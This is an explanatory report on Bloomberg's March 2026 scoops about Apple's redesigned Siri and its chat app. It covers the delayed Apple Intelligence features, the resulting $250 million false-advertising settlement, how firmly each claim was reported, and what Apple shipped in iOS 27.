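# Bloomberg's March 2026 reports on Apple's Siri app and the iOS 27 Siri overhaul

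## What was Siri before March 2026, and why was Apple rebuilding it?

Siri is the voice assistant built into the iPhone and other Apple devices. It answers or carries out requests that users speak or type. At the end of March 2026, Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman wrote that Apple was testing a rebuilt Siri with its own chatbot-style app. Apple presented the product as Siri AI in June 2026 and released it in September with iOS 27, that year's version of the iPhone operating system.

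The project was already late when Gurman wrote about it. Apple had announced the main features of the new Siri in June 2024 and advertised them alongside a new iPhone that fall. It then took two years to deliver them, and during that time agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over the advertising.

### How the older Siri worked

Siri began as a spin-off from a project at SRI International, a research institute in California. Its makers first released it as an iPhone app. Apple bought it, then made it part of the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Its basic design lasted for more than a decade.

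When a user said "Set the timer for 10 minutes," speech-recognition software first turned the sound into text. A second program matched the text to the most likely of the request types that Siri's engineers had provided for (start a timer) and pulled out the detail it needed (ten minutes). Siri then ran the code for that command and gave a ready-made reply. It handled calls, reminders, weather and directions in roughly the same way, and Apple's staff wrote its jokes in advance too.

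Such a system reliably handles the commands on its list but almost nothing else, and each new kind of request requires new code. Apple did not open Siri to other companies' apps until 2016, and then only for a few purposes, such as messaging, payments and ride-hailing. Early reviewers liked the voice recognition but complained that they had to phrase requests stiffly. Follow-up questions did not work until iOS 11, in 2017.

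A chatbot is a program that holds a written or spoken conversation. Current chatbots, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, use a large language model to generate replies. This is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It takes the user's message and the conversation so far, and produces an answer a word or part of a word at a time. Because it uses this context instead of matching requests to a list of commands, odd phrasing and follow-up questions cause much less trouble. However, where the older Siri would apologize or offer a web search, a language model may produce a fluent answer that is false.

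A language model on its own also produces only text or speech. Other software has to turn that output into commands the phone can run, such as starting a timer or sending a photo. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as operating apps, as well as answering. The Siri that Apple eventually built is meant to be both a chatbot and an agent, but in 2024 Apple mostly promised the agent.

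The redesign also involves two other parts of the iPhone. Spotlight is Apple's system for searching a device, and Siri uses its index too. The Dynamic Island is the small interactive area around the camera cutout at the top of recent iPhone screens.

### What Apple announced in June 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Apple had nothing comparable. Gurman wrote in October 2023 that the industry's sudden enthusiasm for AI had caught Apple's executives off guard and that they had been scrambling since late 2022. Clarkson Law Firm, representing iPhone buyers, later quoted that passage against Apple in its *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

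Apple responded on 10 June 2024 by announcing Apple Intelligence, a collection of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where it previews new software each June. Many of the features were modest, such as tools for rewriting text, notification summaries and custom emoji. The ambitious part was a version of Siri with three new abilities.

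- Personal context is the ability to draw on a user's messages, emails, photos and other data to answer a request. Apple's examples were "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" and "When is Mom's flight landing?"
- Onscreen awareness is the ability to use what is on the screen. Someone reading a message that contains an address could ask Siri to do something with "this address" without repeating it.
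- Actions inside apps would let Siri operate Apple's apps and other companies' apps, with hundreds of new actions. One example was "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia."

The older design could not handle these requests because engineers cannot write a fixed command for every combination of person, source and app. For the podcast, Siri has to work out which contact is Jamie, search texts and emails, recognize a recommendation that may not contain the word "podcast", identify the episode, and start it in the right app. For the flight, it has to find the flight number in someone's message and check it against live tracking data. Software that interprets loose language has to choose these steps, and it has to be right nearly every time, because a wrong guess could send the barbecue photos to the wrong person.

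In its press release, Apple wrote that Siri "will be able to" do these things, but its advertising that fall was less careful to present them as future features.

### From spring 2025 to spring 2026

The iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024, and Apple marketed it as built for Apple Intelligence. The first Apple Intelligence features reached users in October. Siri got a new look, a way to type requests and somewhat better handling of natural phrasing. It could later pass harder questions to ChatGPT with the user's permission, but it still had none of the three abilities Apple had announced.

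By then, people who followed Apple already expected a wait. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) lists the archive of software developer Michael Tsai's blog, including a post from 8 July 2024 headed "Apple Intelligence for Siri in Spring 2025." In early March 2025, Apple announced that the features would be delayed and withdrew the advertisements that showed them. Tsai's headings for the rest of that month include a leaked Siri team meeting and a leadership change, in which Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset, took over Siri from John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI.

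The new date was 2026. More precisely, MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025) gave the reported target as iOS 26.4, an update due in March or April of that year. (Apple went straight from iOS 18 to iOS 26 in 2025, when it began numbering its systems by year, so iOS 26.4 is a mid-cycle update to the version after the one for which Apple had first planned the features.)

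### The lawsuit over the missing features

On 19 March 2025, less than two weeks after news of the delay, an iPhone buyer named Peter Landsheft sued Apple in federal court in California. Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025) described the suit as the latest fallout from Apple's admission. The suit was combined with seven similar cases. By July 2025 the combined complaint was more than 200 pages long, with 69 named plaintiffs and claims under the consumer laws of nearly every state.

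The plaintiffs mainly alleged that Apple had sold phones by advertising software that did not exist. They pointed above all to a commercial, first broadcast around the iPhone 16 launch, in which the actor Bella Ramsey uses the new Siri as if it already worked. In one advertisement, Siri names a person the user had met at a particular place months earlier. According to Clarkson Law Firm, which represented Landsheft, Apple had no real working version at the time and no reasonable basis for believing it could deliver one on those phones. The buyers said they would have paid less, or not bought the phones, had they known. To show that the feature mattered to customers, their lawyers cited a November 2024 Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers wanted an upgraded Siri more than any other Apple Intelligence feature.

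The advertising industry's own watchdog, the National Advertising Division, also criticized Apple in April 2025 for placing an unqualified "Available Now" banner above descriptions of several features, including the new Siri, that were not yet available when the iPhone 16 launched. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) recounts that the watchdog found Apple's footnoted qualifications inadequate. The finding seems to be weak evidence at best of what Apple's engineers believed in 2024, but it is fairly damaging to Apple on the question of what a shopper would have understood.

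Apple asked the court in September 2025 to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown that they relied on any particular statement about Siri. It also argued that the marketing was not misleading, since Apple had delivered nearly two dozen other Apple Intelligence features and had said from the start that the features would arrive over time. The plaintiffs record both arguments in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026). The second argument has some force against a complaint about Apple Intelligence as a whole, but much less against a commercial that showed one specific feature working.

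The two sides settled before any court ruled on these arguments, signing the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million and continued to deny wrongdoing. It told Reuters that it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features" so it could concentrate on its products (Nellis, 2026, *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M*).

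The settlement covers U.S. residents who bought one of seven iPhone models in the United States, not for resale, between 10 June 2024, the day of the WWDC announcement, and 29 March 2025. The models are the iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, 16, 16e, 16 Plus, 16 Pro and 16 Pro Max. Claimants must also confirm that they expected an Apple Intelligence feature for Siri when they bought the phone and did not receive it.

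The settlement starts from $25 per phone and adjusts that figure to the number of valid claims, up to $95. The $250 million also has to cover lawyers' fees and administration, and there are about 37 million eligible phones, so if every owner filed a claim, the share per phone would be under $7. The Apple newsletter TidBITS calculated that payments would fall to $25 if owners claimed for about 7 million phones and reach $95 if they claimed for about 1.8 million (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). In November 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive at least $61.06 per phone, the amount their experts think buyers overpaid. On TidBITS's assumptions, that implies somewhat under 3 million claims.

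Tsai thought $25 was poor consolation for someone who had bought an $800 phone for features that never came, but he could not think of an obviously better remedy, since a longer return period does little for people who no longer have their old phone. Five of the named plaintiffs objected because they thought some claims were worth much more than others, and they wanted the court to divide the buyers into subclasses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), filed on 17 July, reasoning that the missing features had the same value on every eligible phone.

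As of early December 2026, nobody has received any money. Buyers have until 21 December to file a claim, object or opt out. The judge will hold the final approval hearing on 24 February 2027, and MacRumors expects payments to begin several months after that (*Siri AI Settlement*, 2026). An appeal would delay them. Apple faces a separate suit from investors, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, who argue that the AI delays cost shareholders billions (Fortune, 2026).

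### February and March 2026

The new target date also began to slip while the lawyers negotiated. On 11 February 2026, Bloomberg reported that testing had run into problems in recent weeks. Apple had planned to release the new abilities in iOS 26.4 in March, but was now working to spread them over later versions, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026). Some might wait until iOS 26.5 in May, and others until iOS 27 in September. A month before the report, Apple and Google had announced that Google's Gemini models would help power the new Siri.

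Apple did not break a public promise by missing the March target, which came from press reports. It had committed only to releasing the features before the end of 2026, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul*. But Apple had already missed one date and pulled its advertisements as a result, so it had little room for further delay within that year.

On 23 March Apple announced the dates of its next WWDC, which would open with a presentation on Monday, 8 June. The same day, its lawyers and the iPhone buyers' lawyers met with a mediator for the third time. They had reached a confidential agreement in principle at the second session, in December. Apple had still not released to the public any of the three abilities it had announced 21 months earlier. Bloomberg published its report on the Siri app on 24 March.

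## What did Bloomberg report between 24 and 31 March 2026, and on what evidence?

Bloomberg published Gurman's three reports on 24, 26 and 31 March 2026. The day before the first, Apple (2026) announced that WWDC would open with a keynote on 8 June. Apple promised "AI advancements" but did not mention Siri, so most of what the public learned about the new design that spring came from Bloomberg.

### The three reports

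On 24 March Gurman reported that Apple was testing a dedicated Siri app for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, in which people could type or talk to Siri and return to past conversations. Apple was also trying out new looks for Siri, including one in the Dynamic Island. An "Ask Siri" menu item would send selected text or other content to a new conversation, and a "Write with Siri" keyboard option would open Apple's existing writing tools. He said the updated Siri was code-named Campo and that Apple would present it on 8 June. The full text is in *Apple plans AI reboot With Siri app* (2026), which the Indian news site ThePrint republished automatically from Bloomberg's news service.

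Near the end of his report, Gurman wrote that many people working on the project believed most of the Siri features Apple announced in 2024, including access to personal data and onscreen awareness, would not be ready until the fall. In February, Bloomberg had reported that some might arrive in May. Gurman added that Apple employees were already testing versions of iOS 27 that contained the features.

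The chat format was also a change of direction for Apple. Craig Federighi, its head of software engineering, had told the technology site Tom's Guide in June 2025 that people should not have to go to "some chat experience" to do things on their devices. Gurman wrote that the rapid adoption of ChatGPT had made this position hard to keep, though he thought Apple was unlikely to call the new Siri a chatbot.

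On 26 March, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to let services such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer requests through Siri, as ChatGPT already could, using a system called Extensions. This was separate from Apple's deal with Google for the models inside Siri. It was unclear whether Apple would admit any AI app or approve each one, according to the Bloomberg text in The Star's *Apple plans to open up Siri to rival AI assistants* (2026). Google's shares fell to their low for the day on the news and closed down 3.4%, while Apple's barely moved.

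Gurman covered the app and Extensions again in his newsletter on 29 March. Two days later he reported that Apple was testing a Siri that could carry out several commands in one request. Thurrott's *Apple Wants Siri to Act on Multiple Requests at Once* quotes his example of asking Siri to check the weather, create a calendar appointment and send a message. In the same report, he described a keyboard that could correct typing errors and suggest grammar fixes and alternative words. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once* noted that Apple had not decided whether to put that keyboard in iOS 27.

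### How firmly Bloomberg put each claim

Bloomberg was much surer of some of these claims than of others.

| How Bloomberg put it | Claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Apple will unveil the new Siri on 8 June | 24 March |
| Planned, but could change or slip | Siri will work with rival assistants | 26 March |
| Already in employees' test versions, expected in the fall | Siri can use personal data and what is on the screen | 24 March |
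| Work under way | Siri will replace Spotlight | 24 March |
| In testing | A dedicated Siri app | 24 March |
| In testing, for iOS 27 | Several commands in one request | 31 March |
| An idea in testing | "Ask Siri" and "Write with Siri" | 24 March |
| One design among several in testing | Siri in the Dynamic Island | 24 March |
| In testing, with no decision on release | A keyboard that suggests other words | 31 March |
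| A plan for some later time | Moving through an app's menus by voice | 24 March |

A reader skimming the articles could easily miss these distinctions and take everything in them as settled. Gurman typically gave the caveat once and then described the feature in the future tense. For example, he introduced Ask Siri as part of an idea that Apple was testing, and in the next sentence wrote that it "will appear in menus across built-in apps." He gave the caveat about the Dynamic Island design at the end of a detailed description of how it worked.

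### Who was behind the reports

The reports rest mainly on unnamed sources. Bloomberg said they had knowledge of the matter and wanted anonymity because the plans were private or unannounced. It did not say how many there were, what jobs they held, or whether they had used the software themselves. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment on the reports of 24 and 26 March.

In the 26 March report, Gurman also quoted a message inside test versions of Apple's software, which explained that Extensions let other companies' agents work with "Siri, the Siri app and other features." This is probably the week's strongest piece of evidence, because it is a quoted text rather than someone's recollection. Somebody at Apple had written an explanation of the feature for users, and it mentioned a Siri app as separate from Siri. The message doesn't show that Apple had decided to release Extensions or the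 app, since companies often remove features before a launch, and Gurman warned in the same article that the plans could still change or be delayed.

Readers had to judge the remaining claims by Gurman's record, which iDrop News' *Siri’s Next Act* describes fairly generously. Gurman had predicted that the new Siri would miss its expected release in iOS 18.4 in spring 2025, long before Apple admitted it. He had also been the first to report that Apple was looking to work with Google, which proved correct. But iDrop News noted that Gurman does not get everything right, and he had recently reported the opposite about the Siri app.

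### The January report that ruled out an app

On 21 January 2026 Gurman reported that Apple would turn Siri into a chatbot that year. He gave the code name as Campos, which he later changed to Campo. He wrote that Apple was testing the chatbot internally as a standalone app but "doesn't plan to offer that version to customers," and would instead build it into its operating systems. The Bloomberg text, reprinted in The Star's *Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (2026), also describes an earlier app called Veritas, which Apple made in 2025 strictly for testing. MacRumors' *A Siri Chatbot is Coming in iOS 27* (2026) said the chatbot "won't be offered in app form."

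On 24 March, nine weeks after the January statement, Gurman described an app with pinned chats and a search function. His article did not mention the earlier statement. MacRumors wrote that plans appeared to have changed, and a MacRumors reader commented that perhaps Gurman had just been wrong.

Apple had plausible reasons to change its plans. The app already existed as a test version in January, so Apple only had to decide to release it to customers. People also hold many separate conversations with a chatbot and need somewhere to find them again. On the day of the January report, John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, had complained that even when Siri got something right, he could never go back to it (Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026)).

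Apple's wider release schedule also changed. In January, Apple planned to release the 2024 features first, with the old interface, and the chatbot months later, but by late March both were due in the fall. M.G. Siegler also saw a change of plan, as the title *Apple Realizes There Should Be An App For That* suggests.

On the other hand, nine weeks is a short time to reverse a decision about a product due to be presented in June. Gurman's sources on the test app may have known that it existed without knowing what Apple's executives intended to do with it. Both reports could also be literally true, because "that version" in the January report could mean only the internal test app and not the one Apple later designed for customers.

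A change of plan seems more likely than a mistake in January, mainly because Gurman already knew about the app then and was wrong only about its future. But neither article dates or describes Apple's decision, so a mistake remains possible. Either way, his information about what Apple was testing proved more reliable than his information about what it would release.

### How other outlets repeated the story

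Many news sites covered the reports but added little evidence. The Star and ThePrint republished Bloomberg's text. Reuters ran short summaries that credited Bloomberg, including *Apple plans to open Siri to rival AI services, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) and *Apple tests Siri feature that handles multiple commands at once* (2026). For the first, Reuters asked Apple for comment and got no immediate response. Technology sites mostly rewrote Bloomberg's articles and added background or opinion.

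Dozens of such articles still amount to one source, because any mistake in Bloomberg's reporting would have appeared in all of them. They would have strengthened the case if their reporters had confirmed the plans with other people at Apple or by seeing the software. Bloomberg may well have spoken to several people, but readers could not tell how many, or whether they had learned of the plans independently.

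Several outlets also made the claims firmer than Bloomberg had:

- iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App and Chatbot Experience in iOS 27* (2026) has "launch" in its headline, although the article underneath correctly describes an app in testing.
- Tom's Guide's *A massive Siri overhaul is coming to your iPhone* refers to plans that include "launching it as a standalone app."
- PhoneArena's *Siri rumored to return to "her" roots in iOS 27* has Apple releasing the app later in the year, and even has Siri returning to the App Store, which Bloomberg had not reported.
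- Curry (2026), in *Apple’s New Siri With ChatGPT-Like Features Could Be Coming Soon*, wrote that the new Siri was "set to launch" at the June conference, where Apple normally only previews its software.
- PYMNTS's *Apple Says It Will Let Siri Access Multiple AI Assistants* attributes the plan to Apple in its headline, although Apple had not replied to the site's questions.

Bloomberg's wording probably contributed to the confusion. The 24 March article describes Apple as testing "a dedicated Siri app for the iPhone, iPad and Mac later this year," which combines a test that was already happening with a release that might follow.

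Other outlets also changed smaller details of Bloomberg's reports. Bloomberg reported that Ask Siri would appear in the menus of Apple's built-in apps, but iClarified said it would work on text in any app. PhoneArena mistook Campo for the app's name, and in April eWeek's *iOS 27 Siri App* (2026) made the same mistake with the older spelling, Campos. Engadget's *Apple could give Siri a standalone app and an 'Ask Siri' button* was more careful, noting that Apple had confirmed only Gemini's role, but it still confused Ask Siri with the new conversational style as a whole.

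### Bloomberg's follow-ups before WWDC

Gurman reported more details in April and May. According to MacRumors' *WWDC 2026 Graphic Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026), he wrote on 19 April that Apple's WWDC artwork hinted at the glowing cursor in the new Siri, and that the Siri app would come preinstalled. Later that month, Gurman (2026) reported a Siri mode for the iPhone's camera, with tools for scanning nutrition labels and saving contact details. On 5 May, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported that the plan for outside AI services also covered tasks such as writing text and making images.

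In a mid-May newsletter, Gurman reported a privacy feature that would let users keep their Siri conversations for 30 days, a year or forever, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026). He also expected Apple to label the new Siri a beta, meaning unfinished software that people can try. His evidence again came from Apple's internal test versions, which carried the label and had a switch for leaving the beta. Apple World Today's *Apple’s upcoming ChatGPT-like Siri will have auto-deleting chats* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "strong chance" that the label would remain in the fall.

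On 28 May Bloomberg published pictures of the new Siri and its app. Bloomberg had drawn them itself, although a MacRumors headline called them "leaked images." Bloomberg's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) said they were based on accounts from unnamed people and on "information viewed by Bloomberg." That suggests its reporters had seen some material firsthand, though the article did not specify what. The pictures made Bloomberg's earlier descriptions easier to check against the real product, but did not independently confirm them. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 leak reveals new Siri design, Camera app, more* said the accompanying article largely repeated Bloomberg's previous reporting, and quoted Bloomberg's warning that Apple's final version could differ.

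In March Gurman described an app with both light and dark color schemes, but in late May he wrote, in a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, that the new Siri interface had only a dark one, at least for the moment. Bloomberg published its last preview, *What to Expect From Apple’s Big AI, Siri and Software Launch* (2026), on 5 June, three days before the keynote.

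## What was the Siri app meant to do, and what did Apple release?

The app Gurman described on 24 March looked a lot like the ChatGPT app. Its main screen would show past conversations in a list or in a grid of rounded rectangles, each with a text preview. Users could pin favorite chats, save older ones, search them all, and start a new one with a prominent plus button.

A conversation would resemble a thread in Apple's Messages app, with chat bubbles and a text box. A toggle would switch voice mode on or off, and users could upload documents and photos for Siri to analyze. New chats would begin with suggested prompts based on the person's past use of Siri. In the text that ThePrint republished, Gurman noted that features like these were already standard in chatbots.

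He added details over the next two months. In May he reported that Siri's replies would include small cards for things like weather, notes and appointments, according to MacRumors (2026). The Next Web relayed his report that users could choose which screen the app opened on. A week before WWDC, he added that chat histories would sync between devices and that Apple employees were comparing the app to Google's Gemini, according to iClarified's *Siri App to Sync Conversations Across Devices via iCloud* (2026).

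### Why Apple had resisted a chat app

This was news because Apple's executives had spent much of the previous year explaining why they did not want a chatbot, not because the technology was surprising. When Federighi dismissed the idea of "some chat experience" in June 2025, he added that Apple's work "wasn't about us building a chatbot," according to Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026). He also told the journalist Joanna Stern that year that Apple Intelligence was "not a bolt-on chatbot on the side."

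Apple argued that help should appear in the apps people are already using. Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) gives the example of a text message in a foreign language, which the Messages app can offer to translate so the user doesn't have to copy it into a chatbot. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, said in the same interview that Apple Intelligence was not "a destination" and had no app of its own. Federighi was also lukewarm about open-ended conversation. He thought it reasonable that people used chatbots as stand-in therapists, but said this was "not the main thing we've set out to do."

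This is a good argument for translating a message or setting a timer, where opening another app is just an extra step. It is much weaker for planning a trip or working through a problem over twenty messages, because those conversations don't belong in any existing app and people often want to come back to them. Millions of people had got used to having such conversations in ChatGPT, which Bloomberg had described in March as a source of pressure on Apple.

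Reporters asked Federighi about the apparent reversal at a question-and-answer session after the June 2026 keynote. He said that Siri was a conversational tool built into the rest of the system and still not "a separate chatbot." 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi explains why Apple made a Siri chatbot app after all* reports him saying that people would want to return to a chat and that Apple "did go back and forth" on how they should do so. He said Apple settled on an app because iPhone users naturally look for things on the home screen.

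That explains why Apple needed somewhere to keep old conversations, but people can also use the app to start new chats, attach files and talk to Siri by voice. This makes it a chatbot in the ordinary sense of the word. Federighi's distinction is about the rest of Siri, which can also read what is on the screen and work inside other apps.

His comment is also relevant to Gurman's January report that Apple would not offer customers an app. If Apple's executives went back and forth on the question, Gurman's sources may well have been right in both January and March. But Federighi did not say when the debate took place, so his comment is only modest support for the idea that Apple changed its plans.

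### How the released app works

In its 8 June announcement, Apple (2026) described the app as the place to "revisit a past conversation or kick off a new one." The fullest descriptions come from guides by people who used test versions over the summer, including Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* and Intriago's (2026) *Siri App* for the magazine iPhone Life. Small details may have changed before the September release.

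| Reported on 24 March | What Apple delivered |
|---|---|
| Past chats in a list or grid | Both, with the list as the default |
| Pinned chats and search | Both |
| Saving older chats | Automatic for most conversations |
| Plus button for new chats | A paper-and-pencil icon starts a chat; the plus button adds attachments |
| Message-style bubbles | Yes |
| Voice toggle | Yes, as separate text and voice modes |
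| Uploading documents and photos | Yes |
| Suggested prompts | Unconfirmed |
| Versions for iPhone, iPad and Mac | Yes, and for the Vision Pro headset |

The market research firm IDC (2026) describes the bubbles and the Vision Pro version in its account of the announcement, and MacRumors' *Apple Unveils All-New Siri App Across iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate* (2026) describes the two modes. Suggested prompts are the only item from March that may be missing, since neither Apple's announcement nor the guides by Engadget and Intriago mention them. The guides also do not mention a choice of opening screen.

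Many conversations start outside the app. At the June session, for example, Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri engineering, asked Siri what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri collected the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri looked that up online. When he swiped down to enlarge the reply, the conversation opened in the Siri app, where he could continue it then or later.

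MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* describes a reviewer's similar experience on a trip to the Italian coast. He photographed a large ship using the Siri mode in the iPhone's camera, and within a few seconds Siri correctly identified it as the Palinuro, an Italian navy training vessel. He asked some follow-up questions, then later found the chat in the app and asked more about the ship's history. In ChatGPT, he would have had to take the picture, open a new chat and upload it first. Chats started in the app use Siri by default, but users can switch to ChatGPT there (Mendes, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, 2026).

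Siri saves these conversations automatically. According to Engadget, it leaves out some short commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song. That makes sense, because within a few weeks such commands would crowd out everything else in the list. Intriago wrote in July that the app keeps a record of any request, so either Apple changed this during testing or he was generalizing.

Users can search or scroll to find an old conversation. Pressing and holding a conversation brings up options to pin, rename or delete it. The MacStories reviewer liked being able to rename chats but turned the grid off immediately because he couldn't pick out the conversation he wanted. He found no way to put chats in folders. He also found no way to select part of a reply, which makes it awkward to copy a single address from a long answer.

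In the version Intriago tested, the app did not ask for confirmation before deleting a conversation, so an accidental deletion could be permanent. It also had no folder of recently deleted chats like the one in Apple's Photos app, which keeps deleted pictures for about a month. Users can also have Siri delete conversations automatically after 30 days or a year, as Gurman had reported in May. Unless they change that setting, Siri keeps all conversations forever, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*.

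The app syncs conversation history across a person's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Someone can start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch or Vision Pro. The watch may also suggest continuing a recent conversation. After the release, Apple listed syncing and pinned chats on its product page, so at least those two features went from testing to release.

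### What a saved history changes

The saved history addresses Gruber's complaint that he could never go back to something Siri had got right. It also lets people continue an old conversation. A language model does not normally retain earlier messages, so the software around it sends them again with each new one, and it can do this days later if it has saved them. For example, someone who asked Siri on Monday to plan five days in Lisbon could reopen the chat on Thursday and write "make the second day less tiring." Siri would receive the original plan along with the request, so it could identify which day to change. However, models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so chatbots may lose track of the beginning of a very long conversation.

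The history is also useful for rereading answers such as recipes or instructions. A 9to5Mac reviewer, who described himself as an average user of AI, had wanted a conversational Siri for some time and found the app convenient for follow-up questions and old chats. The app adds little for quick requests, and AppleInsider's *Siri app vs. Hey Siri* recommends it mainly for longer conversations.

The drawback is that the history can become very personal. The Tom's Guide writer found late-night questions, half-formed thoughts and drafts of messages in hers, all in order and copied to each of her devices. She recommended turning on automatic deletion. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says the company collects the history only from people who opt in to helping it improve Siri.

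### Whether Siri remembers one conversation in the next

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can both keep old conversations and use them, along with saved facts about a user, to tailor later answers. Cult of Mac's *Apple’s AI-powered Siri may forget your chats by design*, published before the launch, suggested that Siri might not do both, and that its answers could be worse as a result.

The released Siri probably lacks this kind of memory, although the evidence is indirect. In its announcement, Apple attributes Siri's knowledge of its user to its access to messages, emails, photos and similar data, and does not mention earlier chats with Siri. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a long guide to the features, does not mention them as a source of information either. Chatbots with a memory usually let people view and erase what is stored, and reviewers who found the deletion options in Siri's settings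 would probably have noticed such a control.

If so, a vegetarian who tells Siri about her diet in one chat may have to repeat it in the next, unless Siri can find it in a message or note. She could also continue the first chat. Siri keeps conversations forever by default, so Apple could have let it consult them. The suggested prompts that Gurman described would have drawn partly on a person's earlier activity, but he did not report that Siri would use old conversations to answer new questions.

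### Reminders to take a break

The day after the keynote, Mendes (2026) reported in *Siri AI might display break reminders in long conversations* that the first test version of iOS 27 contained references to a reminder to take a break, which Siri might display after an especially long conversation. Two weeks later, Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Siri AI soll bei langen Gesprächen an Pausen erinnern* that Siri would also tell the user it was not human.

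Some people become attached to chatbots or talk to them for hours, and in extreme cases users have developed delusions or had existing mental illness get worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already added safeguards, and ChatGPT can show break reminders. A reminder would also fit Apple's stated purpose for Siri. When asked in June whether people could use the new Siri to make an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, Federighi said absolutely not and criticized other chatbots for focusing on keeping users engaged (MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026)).

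It is unclear whether Apple ever switched the reminders on. The evidence for them is code from June, which Apple may have changed or dropped before the release. Apple did not mention them in its announcement, and Engadget's guide to the late-summer test version does not describe them. They may still be in the released version, because a reviewer could easily miss a reminder that appears only after a very long conversation.

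## How do people call up Siri from elsewhere on the device?

People can still start Siri by saying "Hey Siri" or holding the iPhone's side button. In his 24 March report, Gurman described four additions: a new interface in the Dynamic Island, a search field that would replace Spotlight, an "Ask Siri" menu item and a "Write with Siri" option on the keyboard. All four are in iOS 27, although Write with Siri does more than he described. Apple also added a Siri mode to the Camera app, which Gurman first reported in April.

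### The Dynamic Island

In iOS 18, Apple introduced a glow around the edges of the screen that appeared when someone activated Siri. The design Gurman described in March would move Siri to the top of the screen, where it would open in the Dynamic Island with the prompt "Search or Ask." While Siri worked on a request, a pill-shaped indicator labeled "Searching" would appear next to a glowing Siri icon. The Island would then expand into a translucent panel of results, which the user could pull down further to start a conversation.

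In May, Gurman added that people could open the same prompt by swiping down from the top center of any screen, as 9to5Mac reported. Apple announced this gesture on 8 June.

The finished design is close to the one in the March report. MacRumors describes an animation while Siri processes a request, then a bubble that grows into a short response. Swiping down on the response opens a text bar for another question, with a plus button for adding images or documents. Some responses include the small cards that Gurman reported in May. Apple may have changed the "Searching" label, since a screenshot of a test version on JC Mobile App Studio's blog shows "Looking over results" instead. Siri was checking the writer's calendar at the time, so the label might be different during a web search.

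The new gesture replaced the swipe down from the top center of an iPhone that had opened Notification Center, the list of recent alerts, since 2011. Three days before the keynote, Gurman reported that people would have to swipe from the top-left corner to see it, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Notifications Will Slide in From Left Side* (2026). Cult of Mac found that people who don't turn on Siri AI keep the old gesture.

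Apple adjusted the layout over the summer. In the first test version, Siri took up most of the top edge, but the second gave more room to Notification Center on the left and Control Center, the panel of quick settings, on the right. PhoneArena's *Siri just hijacked my favorite iPhone gesture* included a poll in which eight of 13 readers wanted the old swipe back, but 13 is far too few to show what iPhone owners in general think. The article also says that Apple changed the gesture for Control Center on the iPhone X in 2017, and that people got used to it after a few months.

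Anyone who doesn't get used to the change can return to the previous assistant, which Apple's *iPhone User Guide* calls Siri Classic. That presumably brings back the old swipe too, but they would lose all the new features.

Some phones can run Siri AI but have no Dynamic Island. In *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island*, Jain tried the swipe on two of them, the iPhone 16e and iPhone 17e, which have a notch instead. It did not work on either. Jain was using the first test version, so Apple may have fixed this later, but its user guide still describes the swipe as a way to use the Dynamic Island. Owners of these phones can hold the side button instead.

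### One field for searching and asking

In the old Spotlight, people swiped down on the Home Screen, typed the first letters of an app or contact, and tapped the result. The replacement Gurman described in March would let them look for a file or ask a general question in the same place.

Apple described the change more modestly in June, saying it had "integrated" Siri AI into Spotlight on the iPad and Mac. In practice, the two are now hard to tell apart. On a Mac, pressing Command and the space bar, the longtime Spotlight shortcut, opens a "Search or Ask" field, according to MacRumors. On an iPhone, swiping down from the Dynamic Island or the middle of the Home Screen opens the same field. After the release, Klosowski (2026) wrote in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that someone who pulls down the screen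 just to find a contact is now invoking Siri too.

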